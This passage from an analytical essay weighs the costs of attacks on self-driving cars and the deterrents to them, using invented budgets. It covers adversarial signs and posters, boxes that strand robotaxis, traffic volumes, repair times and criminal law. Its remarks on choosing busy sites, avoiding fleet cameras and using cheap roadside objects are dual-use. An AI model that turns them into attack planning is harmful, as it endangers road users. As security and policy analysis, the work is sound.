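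Robotaxis should be harder to fool this way. Sato and colleagues point out that a stored map or lidar could reveal that the detected lane is wrong, and robotaxis usually have both. The 97.5% applies to one driver-assistance product that most passing cars do not have.

### How many vehicles pass

Each mile a car drives takes it past every point on one mile of road. If a fleet spreads its driving evenly, then

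weekly passes at a point = fleet miles per week ÷ road-miles served

Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week. Assuming they drive on 10,000 miles of road, they pass each point on average 400 times a week, or about 57 times a day.

The real road network is larger. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) lists operating areas that add up to about 1,590 square miles, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports the addition of nearly 250 more in late October. The Federal Highway Administration's table *Urbanized Areas* (2026) gives 24,451 miles of road on 1,637 square miles for greater Los Angeles, or about 15 miles per square mile. Greater New York has about 13. At the Los Angeles density, Waymo serves about 27,600 miles of road, and its vehicles pass the average point 145 times a week, or 21 times a day. That is a little over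 a third of the first estimate.

The average hides large differences between cities. Each city's weekly mileage for the first half of 2026 is the difference between Waymo's totals for December 2025 and June 2026, divided by the number of weeks. The table divides that mileage by the city's road-miles, estimated from Herger's areas at 15 road-miles per square mile.

| Area | Miles per week | Road-miles served | Passes per day at an average point |
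|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 1.13 million | 1,800 | 90 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1.12 million | 4,950 | 32 |
| Phoenix | 0.91 million | 5,250 | 25 |
| Austin | 0.40 million | 2,250 | 25 |

These figures are rough. The areas date from September and some are lower bounds, which makes the number of passes too high. Only Los Angeles has its own figure for road density. The figures count cars travelling in both directions, so about half as many would meet a sign facing one way.

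Traffic is also uneven within a city. In greater Los Angeles, freeways make up 2.5% of the road-miles and carry 46% of the traffic. About 178,000 vehicles a day pass an average point on a freeway, compared with 5,300 on other roads. Ordinary cars with driver assistance use the freeways, though Waymo's driverless cars don't for now. On city streets, Waymo's driving largely follows rider demand, so its cars are probably concentrated on the busier streets.

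There seems to be no published count of Waymos at a single junction, but general traffic allows a rough estimate. Suppose a large junction in Los Angeles carries 50,000 vehicles a day, 9.5 times the average for a point off the freeways. If Waymos follow the same pattern, about 850 pass through it each day. Around 210 of those would pass a sign on one of the four approaches, compared with 45 for a sign on an average street.

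Tesla has nearly 390 subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for every Waymo, but even if all the subscribed cars were in the United States, they would make up about 0.7% of registered vehicles. By the same arithmetic, an average Los Angeles street would see 37 of them a day, fewer than half the number of Waymos. The true figure is likely higher because Teslas are more common in Los Angeles than in most places. Still, a robotaxi fleet that works all day in a small area can be as common on a given street as a product with far more users.

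The number of automated vehicles that pass an attack will probably grow. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, about twice as many as in October. Twice as many would pass a given point if the service area stayed the same, but the area is growing too, so the increase should be smaller.

### How long an attack stays in place

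The number of vehicles that meet an attack also depends on how soon someone removes it. New York City's transport department took an average of 1.6 business days to repair priority regulatory signs between July and October 2025, against a target of three. Pothole repairs, a rough guide to how fast a city deals with something on the road surface, took 2.25 calendar days.

In San Francisco, where Waymo has its largest fleet, the local transport agency (SFMTA) aims to address every report of a hazardous traffic sign within 24 hours, according to its *Percentage of streets-related customer requests addressed within timeliness standards*. The city aims to respond to potholes within 72 hours.

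In each case, the repair time is measured from when the city receives a report. Drivers report a missing stop sign quickly because it is dangerous to everyone, but they may never report a sign that has a few odd marks if they can still read it normally. The time before anyone reports such a sign could therefore be much longer than the repair time, and no statistics cover it.

### A worked example

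Suppose an attacker alters one sign on an approach to the busy Los Angeles junction, where 200 Waymos a day will pass it. He wants them to brake hard for no reason, and each hard stop is worth $1,000 to him. He might be a rival or an extortionist, since a fraudster would have to be there in person. If the altered sign stays up for three days, one before anyone reports it and two before it is repaired, N is 600.

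For the chance of success on each pass, assume that the model misreads the sign 10% of the time, half of those errors change how the car drives, and a fifth of those changes are severe enough to count. That makes s 1%. Crafting costs $13,200, the invented budget for an attacker with AI assistance, and placement costs $300. A 10% chance of a punishment equivalent to $20,000 adds $2,000. Then

expected gain = 600 × 0.01 × $1,000 − $13,200 − $300 − $2,000 = −$9,500

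He would need each of his six expected successes to be worth about $2,580 to break even. The next table shows how that value changes with removal time and success per pass, with the other assumptions held fixed.

| Success per pass | Removed after 1 day | After 3 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $77,500 | $25,800 | $5,540 |
| 1% | $7,750 | $2,580 | $554 |
| 10% | $775 | $258 | $55 |

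Doubling the removal time helps the attacker as much as doubling the success rate, s, because the calculation uses only their product. But s is far more uncertain. Plausible removal times range from a day to two weeks, a factor of 14, while plausible values of s span a factor of 100 or more, and for many attacks the right value is zero. An attacker would therefore learn more from a better estimate of s than from studying the city's repair times. Placement costs $300 and barely affects the result. Crafting accounts for 85% of the cost, which makes it attractive to copy a design to other sites.

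The break-even values in the bottom right of the table are too low, however, because they assume that the operator does nothing. A 10% success rate for 14 days would mean 280 hard stops on the same approach. If Waymo sent someone to inspect it after five stops, the attacker would get about five successes however good the pattern was, because a better pattern would be removed sooner. The break-even value could then not fall below $3,100.

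Five hard stops in three days would stand out to anyone who sorted requests for remote assistance by location, if the stops led to requests at all. Waymo's cars in California asked for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter, which Hubbard calculates as 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. If the approach is a twentieth of a mile long, 200 passes a day cover ten miles, so the operator should expect about one request there every 20 days. A hiding attack might go unnoticed for longer, because a car that runs a stop sign without hitting anything may not ask for help, but most such errors would also gain the attacker nothing.

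With driver assistance, no fleet operator is watching for repeated errors at one junction. Each motorist sees a single odd swerve or stop and drives on, and it may take a crash before anyone connects the incidents. The attack could therefore stay in place much longer, which for the attacker partly offsets the driver's ability to correct the error.

### Reach and aim

An attacker who wants many victims should prefer a busy site, but more people will see him there and more of the target vehicles' cameras will record him. About 850 Waymos pass through the junction each day, or one every 100 seconds on average, so an attacker who works there for two minutes would probably be recorded by at least one. On the average Los Angeles street, with 90 passes a day, the chance is roughly one in eight.

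Such footage can help the police. In Denver, they suspect one man of egging Waymos about 30 times since September 2026. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that they have photos and video of him and have identified his car, which belongs to a company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers. Someone who alters a sign spends less time near the cars than a man who throws eggs at them, but the altered sign stays behind, so investigators know which stretch of road to look for in the recordings.

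A fixed object also affects whichever cars come along. Suppose a kidnapper knows that his victim's robotaxi will pass the junction within a day of his altering the sign. On average, about 100 other Waymos will get there first. If the attack works on 10% of passes, it will disrupt about ten of them, and the victim's car will have a 90% chance of driving by unaffected. A more effective pattern would be more likely to affect the victim's car, but it would also disrupt more of the earlier cars and give the operator more reason to investigate before the victim arrives.

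Fraudsters have a similar problem, because they profit from a needless stop only if they are in the robotaxi or close behind it. At a 1% success rate, a fraudster would have to follow robotaxis past the sign about 100 times for each expected success, and his car would appear repeatedly in Waymo's recordings. An attack using light or a display would let him choose when to act, but he would have to bring the equipment to the scene of the crash he plans to blame on the robotaxi.

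## Whether cheaper methods achieve the same end

Even a perception attack that would pay for itself is a poor choice if a cheaper method does the same job. The best-known version of this objection concerns a stop sign and began as a criticism of researchers. By 2018, dozens of papers had proposed defences against tiny changes to images and presented this as security work. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether anyone who wanted to harm a self-driving car would bother with such changes.

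### The knocked-over stop sign

Their argument has four steps, although they don't number them and leave the last one mostly implicit:

1. The attacker wants an event, such as a crash or a blocked junction, and doesn't care whether a machine-learning model makes an interesting mistake along the way.
2. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it over removes it for every car, in any light and from any angle.
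3. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and never depends on transfer, whereas a subtle pattern takes expertise and may not work on the real car.
4. The subtle pattern has no advantage large enough to justify the extra cost.

A rational attacker would simply knock over a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues say that judging whether an attack is realistic involves weighing "the economics of how easy an attack is to implement" against how well it works. They add that people already knock over stop signs.

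If an attacker saws down a sign, a detector that reports no sign is correct, so the car hasn't strictly been fooled. That makes no difference to an attacker who wants a crash. Against driver assistance, sawing down the sign should work even better than putting a sticker on it, because the driver can still see a sign with a sticker.

The argument is less direct for appearing attacks, because removing a stop sign can't make a car brake for one. But the attacker could put up an ordinary stop sign where there shouldn't be one, which also takes no machine learning.

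Gilmer and colleagues also point to people who already have a reason to fool machine-learning systems. Pirates who stream pay-per-view boxing have to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, and they commonly crop the picture or film a television screen. Their viewers can see the changes but don't mind them, and an attacker who doesn't need to hide changes has little reason to spend effort making them subtle.

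### Cars that have to cope without the sign

Gilmer and colleagues also point out that signs blow over in the wind, some junctions have never had the stop sign they need, and detection models miss some ordinary signs. Designers therefore have to make a self-driving car safe when it detects no sign, whatever the reason.

A map can show where a car should stop even when the car can't detect the sign. Waymo (2020) describes maps that include stop signs, even those facing other drivers, so that its car can determine when a vehicle on a side street is supposed to stop. According to Popular Science's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos*, the maps can also include "implied" stops in car parks that lack the signs they need. A car that relied on such a map would stop at the line whether an attacker had sawn down the sign or hidden it with a sticker. Neither method would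 cause the crash the attacker wanted, though sawing down the sign would have cost less.

A map helps less against an appearing attack, because the car can't safely ignore every sign missing from its map. Road crews put up temporary signs.

Coping safely can also mean stopping, which is what some attackers want. After San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, the safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that automated vehicles generally stop when they are uncertain. The Waymo cars that caused gridlock that weekend were programmed to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and Waymo (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late. Stanford CIS noted that some stuck robotaxis then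 blocked others.

Automated cars do not always cope with road closures. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo issued the recall in June 2026 after several of its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Preparing a car for missing or confusing signs makes a crash harder to cause by either method, but does much less to prevent a stoppage.

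### Boxes and bicycles beside the road

Someone who wants to stop a robotaxi may not need to cause a perception error. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues looked for flaws in planning software. Their tool, PlanFuzz, adds ordinary objects to a simulated scene, moves them around and checks whether the car gives up a manoeuvre without good reason. One of its rules is that a motionless object entirely off the road shouldn't stop a car from following its lane.

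They tested planning software from two open-source driving systems, Autoware and two versions of Baidu's Apollo, and found nine flaws. Seven could make the car stop permanently. One could keep it from changing lanes, so it might never reach its destination, and one caused an emergency stop. The objects that triggered these flaws included cardboard boxes, parked bicycles and pedestrians standing still.

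In one case, Apollo kept a margin of 0.4 metres from objects beside the lane and assumed that its own car was 2.11 metres wide. If a narrow urban lane of 2.7 metres had objects just outside both edges, the software calculated the remaining space as

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

and treated an empty lane as blocked. In another, Apollo was waiting its turn at a four-way stop and counted parked bicycles among the road users who had got there first. The bicycles never left, so the car didn't either.

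PlanFuzz gave the planning software the true size and position of every object, which rules out perception errors as the cause. Wan and colleagues also drove a real car by hand past a box and a rubbish bin in a car park, then ran the recorded lidar data through Autoware. The software detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame.

This supports the knocked-over-sign argument because the car's perception was correct. An attacker who wants a stationary car doesn't need it to misread the scene, and a more robust perception model would have made no difference here. Boxes also cost almost nothing, so an extortionist would recover his costs much sooner than with jamming equipment.

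PlanFuzz, however, needs the planning software's source code to find flaws. With it, the tool took an average of 46 seconds to find each flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours. An attacker doesn't have Waymo's source code, and Wan and colleagues did not test any commercial fleet. They mention a video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes near cones that weren't blocking its way, while its screen showed the surroundings correctly. They suspect a planning flaw but can't confirm it.

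Eight of the nine flaws came from deliberate caution, and the other was probably a programming error. Those eight are hard to fix because a smaller safety margin might prevent some needless stops but cause more collisions. The software is also several years old, and planning software trained on examples may have different weaknesses. But if developers would rather have a stuck car than an injured pedestrian, some harmless objects will probably still be able to stop their cars.

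### What a subtle attack offers in return

A missing stop sign endangers everyone at the junction, whereas a subtle attack can affect machines but not human drivers. Schneier (2019), in *Another Attack Against Driverless Cars*, describes an experiment in which drones projected fake road signs for a tenth of a second at a time, too briefly for people to notice but long enough to fool a Renault Captur's system for advising its driver. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes using LED light to mark a sign with stripes that a camera records but people don't see. This second attack requires details of the camera and access to the model, and can affect only one approaching vehicle at a time.

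This selectivity matters most to a rival, who wants the public to blame the competitor's software. If human drivers crash at the same junction, people will blame the missing sign instead. A terrorist has no such reason to spare other drivers. If stopping the competitor's vehicles is enough, the rival has cheaper options that are also selective, such as Wan and colleagues' boxes, which most human drivers would drive past.

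Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may last longer. The worked example of the altered sign in Los Angeles can show how much the extra time is worth. Suppose the attacker now wants 200 cars a day, none with a stored map, to drive through a stop sign. A sticker has the same costs as before, including $13,200 for crafting, and the same 1% chance of success per pass. If he knocks the sign over instead, none of the cars can detect it, which raises the chance of success to 10%, but the city replaces the sign after a day.

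Knocking over the sign costs $100 in effort and doubles the chance of the $20,000 punishment to 20%. The table shows the cost per expected success.

| Method | One site | Ten sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sign knocked over, replaced after 1 day | $205 | $205 |
| Sticker, removed after 3 days | $2,580 | $603 |
| Sticker, removed after 14 days | $554 | $129 |

At a single site, the sticker is the more expensive option even if it stays up for two weeks. At ten sites it is cheaper if it lasts that long, because the attacker crafts the pattern only once. Durability is therefore worth paying for in a long campaign at many sites, such as an extortionist might plan. But an extortionist's target would be a robotaxi operator, whose maps include the stop signs. The comparison in the table also holds only if the pattern works on the target.

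Gilmer and colleagues also concede that a subtle attack may be easier to deny. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed posters that sign-recognition systems read as traffic signs but that people are supposed to take for logos or street art. They drove two production cars past the posters, ten times in each set-up, and the cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. One car showed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a children-crossing sign.

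That is far better than Wang and colleagues' results with hiding attacks, which succeeded in two of 30 combinations. It also fits their calculation that a car's memory for signs helps appearing attacks. Ma and colleagues recorded what the cars displayed but did not test whether the cars braked. In a separate simulation, though, a poster that imitated a stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier attacks never made it stop.

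The disguise was less convincing. Of 121 people surveyed, only 21% thought the poster showed a real stop sign, but just 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

An attacker can also carry the pattern away. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians wear patterns that work when the wearers stand close together, so they can end the attack by moving apart. Some of these patterns often made the model detect a stop sign without making the vehicle stop.

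Doubt about intent helps a fraudster most, because he has to put his name on a claim. An investigator who recognises an adversarial pattern will have no such doubt, because nobody computes one by accident. Crude objects can be easier to explain as innocent. A cardboard box may just be litter, and Gilmer and colleagues found many shops selling shirts with speed-limit signs on them, though a robotaxi might well ignore such a shirt.

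Subtle attacks can also produce an error of the attacker's choosing. This rarely helps much with road signs, since Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could simply cover one sign with a picture of another. It matters more for steering, because a fallen sign cannot direct a car to a chosen destination. Sun and colleagues observe that earlier attacks aimed at immediate failures such as crashes, whereas JackZebra is meant to bring the car to the attacker's destination while it obeys traffic rules and its passengers suspect nothing.

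A kidnapper is the attacker most likely to pay for an attack on an automated vehicle's perception. An army might also pay to cause an error of its choosing, since it can't get the same result by knocking over a road sign. Russia, however, tried a cheaper method when it used car tyres to protect its bombers.

### The public record

The malicious acts against automated cars that the press had reported by late November 2026 do not appear to include a crafted perception attack. They do include a series in Denver in which a man penned in Waymos with traffic cones (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*).

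This is what the knocked-over-sign argument predicts, but it is weak evidence about the future. One problem is that driverless cars haven't driven very far. If something has not happened in *n* miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* per mile, at the usual 95% confidence level. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026 and now cover roughly 208 million a year. Even if every attack had come to light, the record would be compatible with

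3 ÷ 271.3 million × 208 million ≈ 2.3 attacks a year

and with more than eleven a year if the fleet drove five times as far. Some attacks may also have gone unrecognised, since a successful one can look like a software fault.

Intruders have attacked computer networks for decades, often for money, and have had far more time and opportunity than anyone who wants to fool a robotaxi. Their preference for simple methods is therefore better evidence than the lack of cases on the road. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) relays a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that "Real attackers don't compute gradients." Many adversarial examples depend on computing a gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would alter a model's output, but Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had done so. *A No-Defense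 Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds their view that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

Still, both costs in this comparison can change. AI is making patterns cheaper to craft, and operators may teach their cars to handle cones and boxes better. But a protester whose cone no longer stopped a robotaxi would probably try a wheelie bin or a parked van before hiring a machine-learning engineer, so crude methods would have to become much harder before he had a reason to switch to patterns.

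## Whether the law deters attackers

Anyone who uses a box, a traffic cone or a carefully computed sticker to attack an automated vehicle can be arrested. In the attacker's calculation, this risk is q × F, where q is the chance of punishment and F is its size. In the example of the altered sign in Los Angeles, q was 10% and F was equivalent to $20,000, but both numbers were guesses. Statutes give some idea of F. Research on deterrence suggests that q matters more, but it is much harder to estimate.

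### Punishment as a price

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article he first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to get more out of it than out of anything else he could do with his time and money. He wrote the expected value of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is what the offender gains, including any satisfaction, p is the chance of conviction, and f is the punishment converted into money. U is how much the offender values a given amount. If he values every dollar equally, the expression reduces to Y − p × f, which is how punishment enters the attacker's sum.

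In that simple version, a 20% chance of losing $10,000, a 10% chance of losing $20,000 and a 1% chance of losing $200,000 deter equally well. The 1% chance is the cheapest for the state because it takes the fewest police officers and trials. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to convict few offenders and punish them severely.

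Real offenders probably don't treat the three as equal. Becker showed that someone who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction, while someone who dislikes it responds more to a heavier punishment. Early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States found that the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, which he took as a sign that offenders like risk.

Impatience may also explain why the chance of conviction deters offenders more than the length of the sentence. If an offender gives each year of a prison sentence 20% less weight than the year before, five years count as about 3.4 years at full weight, and ten years as about 4.5. Doubling the sentence from five years to ten therefore makes the deterrent only about a third stronger, whereas doubling the chance of conviction doubles it.

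Later research also finds that certainty deters more than severity. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". In *Deterrence*, Nagin has since narrowed the claim to the certainty of apprehension, as opposed to the severity of what follows. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. He is writing about people's own estimates of the risk, which may be far from the true figure.

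This evidence comes from ordinary crime. Too few people make adversarial stickers for anyone to study them, and an attacker who plans for months may give more thought to a long prison sentence than someone who kicks a car on impulse.

### What an attacker could be charged with

The United States does not appear to have a federal offence specific to interfering with driverless cars, so prosecutors have to rely on general ones. The table lists the main offences that could apply in federal law, in California and in the United Kingdom. The maximum penalties for the two British road traffic offences come from the Law Commission's *Sentencing law in England and Wales*.

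| Law | Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US federal, 18 U.S.C. § 33 | Damaging or tampering with a commercial vehicle in interstate use, with intent to endanger people or reckless disregard for life | 20 years; life imprisonment or execution if someone dies |
| US federal, 18 U.S.C. § 1030 | Intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation | Usually 10 years for a first offence; life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death |
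| California, Vehicle Code § 21464 | Defacing or removing a traffic sign, or attaching anything to it | $5,000 fine; three years in custody if someone is hurt or killed |
| California, Penal Code § 594 | Vandalism that causes at least $400 of damage | Three years and a $10,000 fine, or $50,000 if the damage reaches $10,000 |
| England and Wales, Road Traffic Act, section 22A | Causing danger to road users | Seven years |
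| Great Britain, Road Traffic Act, section 25 | Tampering with a vehicle's mechanism | £1,000 fine |
| United Kingdom, Computer Misuse Act | Unauthorised acts on a computer that risk serious harm | Life, in the gravest cases |

Computer-misuse law may not cover an altered sign, because the attacker never gains access to the car's computer.

The United Kingdom has changed its law to account for automated vehicles. In 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered interference ranging from hacking a car to standing in its way or spray-painting its sensors, and concluded that most of it was already criminal. It was unclear whether a car's "mechanism", which the tampering offence protects, included sensors and software. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settled this by extending the term to automated-driving equipment in or on the vehicle and the software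 installed in it. The change took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The wider definition helps against someone who paints over a lidar, but it does not cover roadside signs, because they are not in or on the vehicle.

Section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* suits a roadside attack better. It applies to anyone who intentionally, and without lawful authority or reasonable cause, puts something on or over a road, or interferes with a vehicle or traffic equipment, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The court must also take into account what the accused is shown to have known. This matters when a sticker looks harmless to people, because someone who designed it to fool cars knew why it was dangerous.

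Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone crashed because of the interference. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v D*, someone had put a sign on a carriageway, and a car had left the road and hit a tree. Tyre marks suggested a sudden swerve, but the court confirmed that the offence requires no proof that the sign caused the accident. This matters for perception attacks because it could be very difficult to prove why a driving model made a particular mistake.

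If someone dies, prosecutors may want a heavier charge. The law commissions noted that the existing options were two forms of manslaughter, one that critics had attacked and one with uncertain boundaries. Parliament therefore created an aggravated offence in the part of the 2024 Act called *Criminal liability for vehicle use*. It applies when a breach of section 22A results in an automated vehicle killing or seriously injuring someone. Section 22A doesn't extend to Scotland, where prosecutors would instead use the common-law offence of culpable and reckless conduct.

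### The missing stop sign in Florida

The best-known American case about a missing stop sign shows how large F can be. Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, a lorry hit a car at a junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, and killed the three young men inside. Investigators found that the stop sign meant to halt the car was lying on the ground. Police charged three friends, aged 19 and 20, who admitted stealing about twenty other signs in the area but denied touching this one. In 1997 a jury convicted them of manslaughter and grand theft, and the judge sentenced each to 30 years, suspended after 15, according to the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Miller v. State* (2001).

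The friends were charged with manslaughter by culpable negligence, which did not require the state to prove that they meant to hurt anyone. The prosecution argued that they had been trying to steal the sign and had left it on the ground when they were interrupted. Someone who alters a sign only to inconvenience robotaxis could therefore face a similar charge if a person died.

But the evidence was weak. Nothing directly connected the friends to the sign. The case depended on when they had stolen the other signs, and a witness testified, "I believe they said the day before." In her closing argument, the prosecutor told the jury that the witness was "relatively certain". She also invited the jurors to judge one defendant's honesty by his eye movements, treating a deputy's remarks about body language as expert evidence. In February 2001 the appeal court reversed the manslaughter convictions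 because of these errors and ordered a new trial. One of the three judges would have acquitted the defendant outright.

Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges that May, and the National Registry of Exonerations now lists the case. According to the registry, the witness said soon after the trial that he had lied because the prosecutor threatened him, which she denied. Several other people said the sign had been down for days before the crash. One driver had seen a lorry reversing towards it, and a defence expert thought something had pushed it over. The three defendants had remained free on bond during the appeal, and they did community service for the signs they admitted stealing.

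So a sentence of up to 15 years in prison ended as no punishment at all for the deaths. The case also exposes a problem that Becker's simple formula hides. If the authorities sometimes punish people who didn't commit the offence, the deterrent is

(chance of punishment if guilty − chance of punishment if innocent) × F

Convicting the wrong person makes the law look tough, but it gives a potential offender less reason to stay innocent.

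### An arrest in Los Angeles and none in Denver

In July 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo in East Hollywood and pulled devices off its roof. Someone called the police, who arrested him on suspicion of vandalism. He was evidently still there when they arrived, so they did not need to work out who he was. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) mentions video from a bystander but none from the car.

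In Denver, by contrast, the police have photos and video of the man accused of egging Waymos about 30 times, as well as his car's registration, but a spokesperson for the district attorney said, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed." Stumpf reports that Waymo disagrees, because it had to take the cars out of service and spend about $2,000 cleaning them. If that covers all the incidents, it comes to less than $70 each, which is less than a lawyer would typically charge for an hour.

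The man trapping Waymos in Denver could still get into trouble. Tangermann reports that the district attorney's office is collecting evidence of possible damage and will work with the city attorney to find "the most appropriate legal mechanism to make this behavior stop". By late November nobody had publicly identified him, and prosecutors were treating the matter as civil, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Perhaps the leasing company could name him quickly, but the police have less reason to press the company if prosecutors see no crime.

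The Denver decision also bears on perception attacks, because a car that stops for a false object suffers no damage either. A sticker defaces a sign, but an attacker who shows a pattern on a screen in his own car, as in JackZebra, or projects light onto the road alters nobody's property. Prosecutors would then need an offence based on danger, and they might struggle to convince a jury that anyone was endangered if the car merely pulled over.

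Neither the police nor the operators seem to publish totals for arrests, prosecutions or lawsuits over attacks on robotaxis. Tangermann mentions an arrest for slashing tyres and a suit by Waymo against vandals, but individual cases like these are little help in estimating q. In a small sample from Denver, Waymo counted at least 30 incidents, its investigator reported seven to the police, and prosecutors had charged nobody by early December. Waymo also often declined to press charges during the attacks in Chandler.

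A useful way to compare the cases is to split q into the steps that have to happen before anyone is punished:

q = chance that someone recognises an attack × chance of identifying the attacker × chance of a charge × chance of a conviction

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The Los Angeles case had already passed the first two steps when the officers arrived. In Denver the attacks are known, but the cases have stalled at identification and charging. The Florida case failed at conviction. For a sticker that few people would recognise, invented chances of 50%, 20%, 50% and 80% give a q of 4%. For a man standing on a car's roof in daylight, invented chances of 100%, 90%, 80% and 80% give about 58%.

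The cases also differ in speed. The Los Angeles man was in custody the same day, while the Denver man has been free since September. If Tyler's ranking is right, that delay weakens the deterrent even if charges eventually follow. News coverage may weaken it further, because anyone who reads about Denver learns that 30 attacks can go unpunished.

### Cameras and roadside objects

Robotaxi cameras should raise q for anyone who attacks a car in person or from inside it. In July 2026 Waymo alerted police in San Mateo, California, to two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from one of its cars. Officers stopped them during the ride. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) describes the incident as one of several that have raised questions about surveillance by driverless cars. The police then requested the interior footage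 as evidence, according to Fox LA's *Teens detained in California after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns in Waymo* (2026). Waymo's policy allows staff to watch live video in urgent circumstances and to share data with the police.

A passenger is the easiest person to identify, since the company has his account details. A stranger on the pavement is harder to identify. Police1 reports that Waymo says it does not use facial recognition or other biometric technology to identify people, so its video shows what someone looked like, but the police have to find out who he is.

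An attacker who leaves an object at the roadside is even harder to identify, because he need not be present when cars react to it and may have left days before anyone finds it. But the cars that pass the object may have recorded when it appeared. At the busy Los Angeles junction, 200 Waymos a day use the approach with the altered sign, or about one every seven minutes. If the operator still has the recordings, investigators can look for the last car to pass the sign before it was altered and the first to pass it afterwards. They then have only a few minutes of other footage to search for the person responsible. On the average Los Angeles street, with about 45 passes a day in one direction, the gap between cars is about half an hour.

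That search works only if someone recognises the alteration before the operator deletes the video. The British law commissions recommended that companies keep data for 39 months so that insurers can settle claims, but this data would record where a car was and whether it was driving itself, not anybody's face. For cars with driver assistance, no operator has footage from a whole fleet to search.

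A delay between the act and its effect also makes intent harder to prove. A man filmed beside a stalled car with a cone in his hand would struggle to offer an innocent explanation, but someone who left a box by the kerb or put up a strange poster could offer one. Design files on his computer could disprove his explanation for the poster, but investigators would first need enough suspicion to get a search warrant. Some offences are easier to prove. Section 22A requires proof that he placed the object deliberately, but not that he wanted a crash.

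The severity of the result probably affects q, the chance of punishment, more than any camera does. A car that brakes for nothing may leave only a log entry, while a death brings detectives, crash investigators and reporters. So q rises together with F, the size of the punishment. With invented figures, an attacker who causes a nuisance might face a 2% chance of losing $5,000, which is an expected penalty of $100. If somebody dies, he might face a 50% chance of a punishment as bad to him as losing $1 million, which is an expected penalty of $500,000. The law should therefore deter attempts to crash cars much more effectively than attempts to stop them.

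### Who has something to lose

Becker observed that a prison sentence generally costs more to people who could earn more outside, and the people most capable of crafting a perception attack tend to have well-paid jobs. Suppose a machine-learning engineer earns $200,000 a year and would get two years in prison if convicted. At a 5% chance of conviction, the expected loss of salary alone is $20,000, more than the invented $13,200 budget for crafting an attack with AI assistance. For someone who earns $20,000 a year, the expected loss is $2,000. The engineer would also struggle to find similar work afterwards. An attacker would have to pay experts for this risk, unless AI makes the experts unnecessary.

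The law strongly deters a rival company because its employees have something to lose and the company could lose its business. Fraudsters may have less to lose, but their chance of being caught, q, is fairly high because video often exposes them.

Extortionists have to communicate with their victim and collect the money, and they may need to attack many times. If each attack carries an independent 5% chance of leading to a conviction, the chance of at least one conviction after ten attacks is about 40%. Using one design at many sites saves money, which makes a perception attack more attractive, but each additional attack also raises the risk of conviction.

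Publicity seekers on a closed track have nothing to fear from the offences in the table. Protesters on public roads have often filmed themselves despite the risk, and some have also objected to the cars' cameras. The group behind San Francisco's traffic-cone protests called the cars "a surveillance nightmare" (Fortune, 2024) and posted its own videos of them.

Each person in a crowd is less likely to be arrested. If a hundred people surround a car and the police arrest five, each person's chance of arrest is 5% on average, and people who are drunk or angry may not consider the risk at all. This weak deterrence helps explain why crowds burn cars, but it is much less useful for predicting attacks on perception.

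Some attackers are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to be worth suing or fining. Prison can still deter them, but their victims may look for someone else to sue. In *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues (2019) found that manufacturers, software makers and sometimes owners could be liable after criminals hack a car. Whether they already knew that someone had exploited the weakness would be important. The paper considered hacking, but similar reasoning could apply to a carmaker that ignored a published sticker attack. That liability would give the carmaker a reason to fix the problem, but it would not deter an attacker who has no money.

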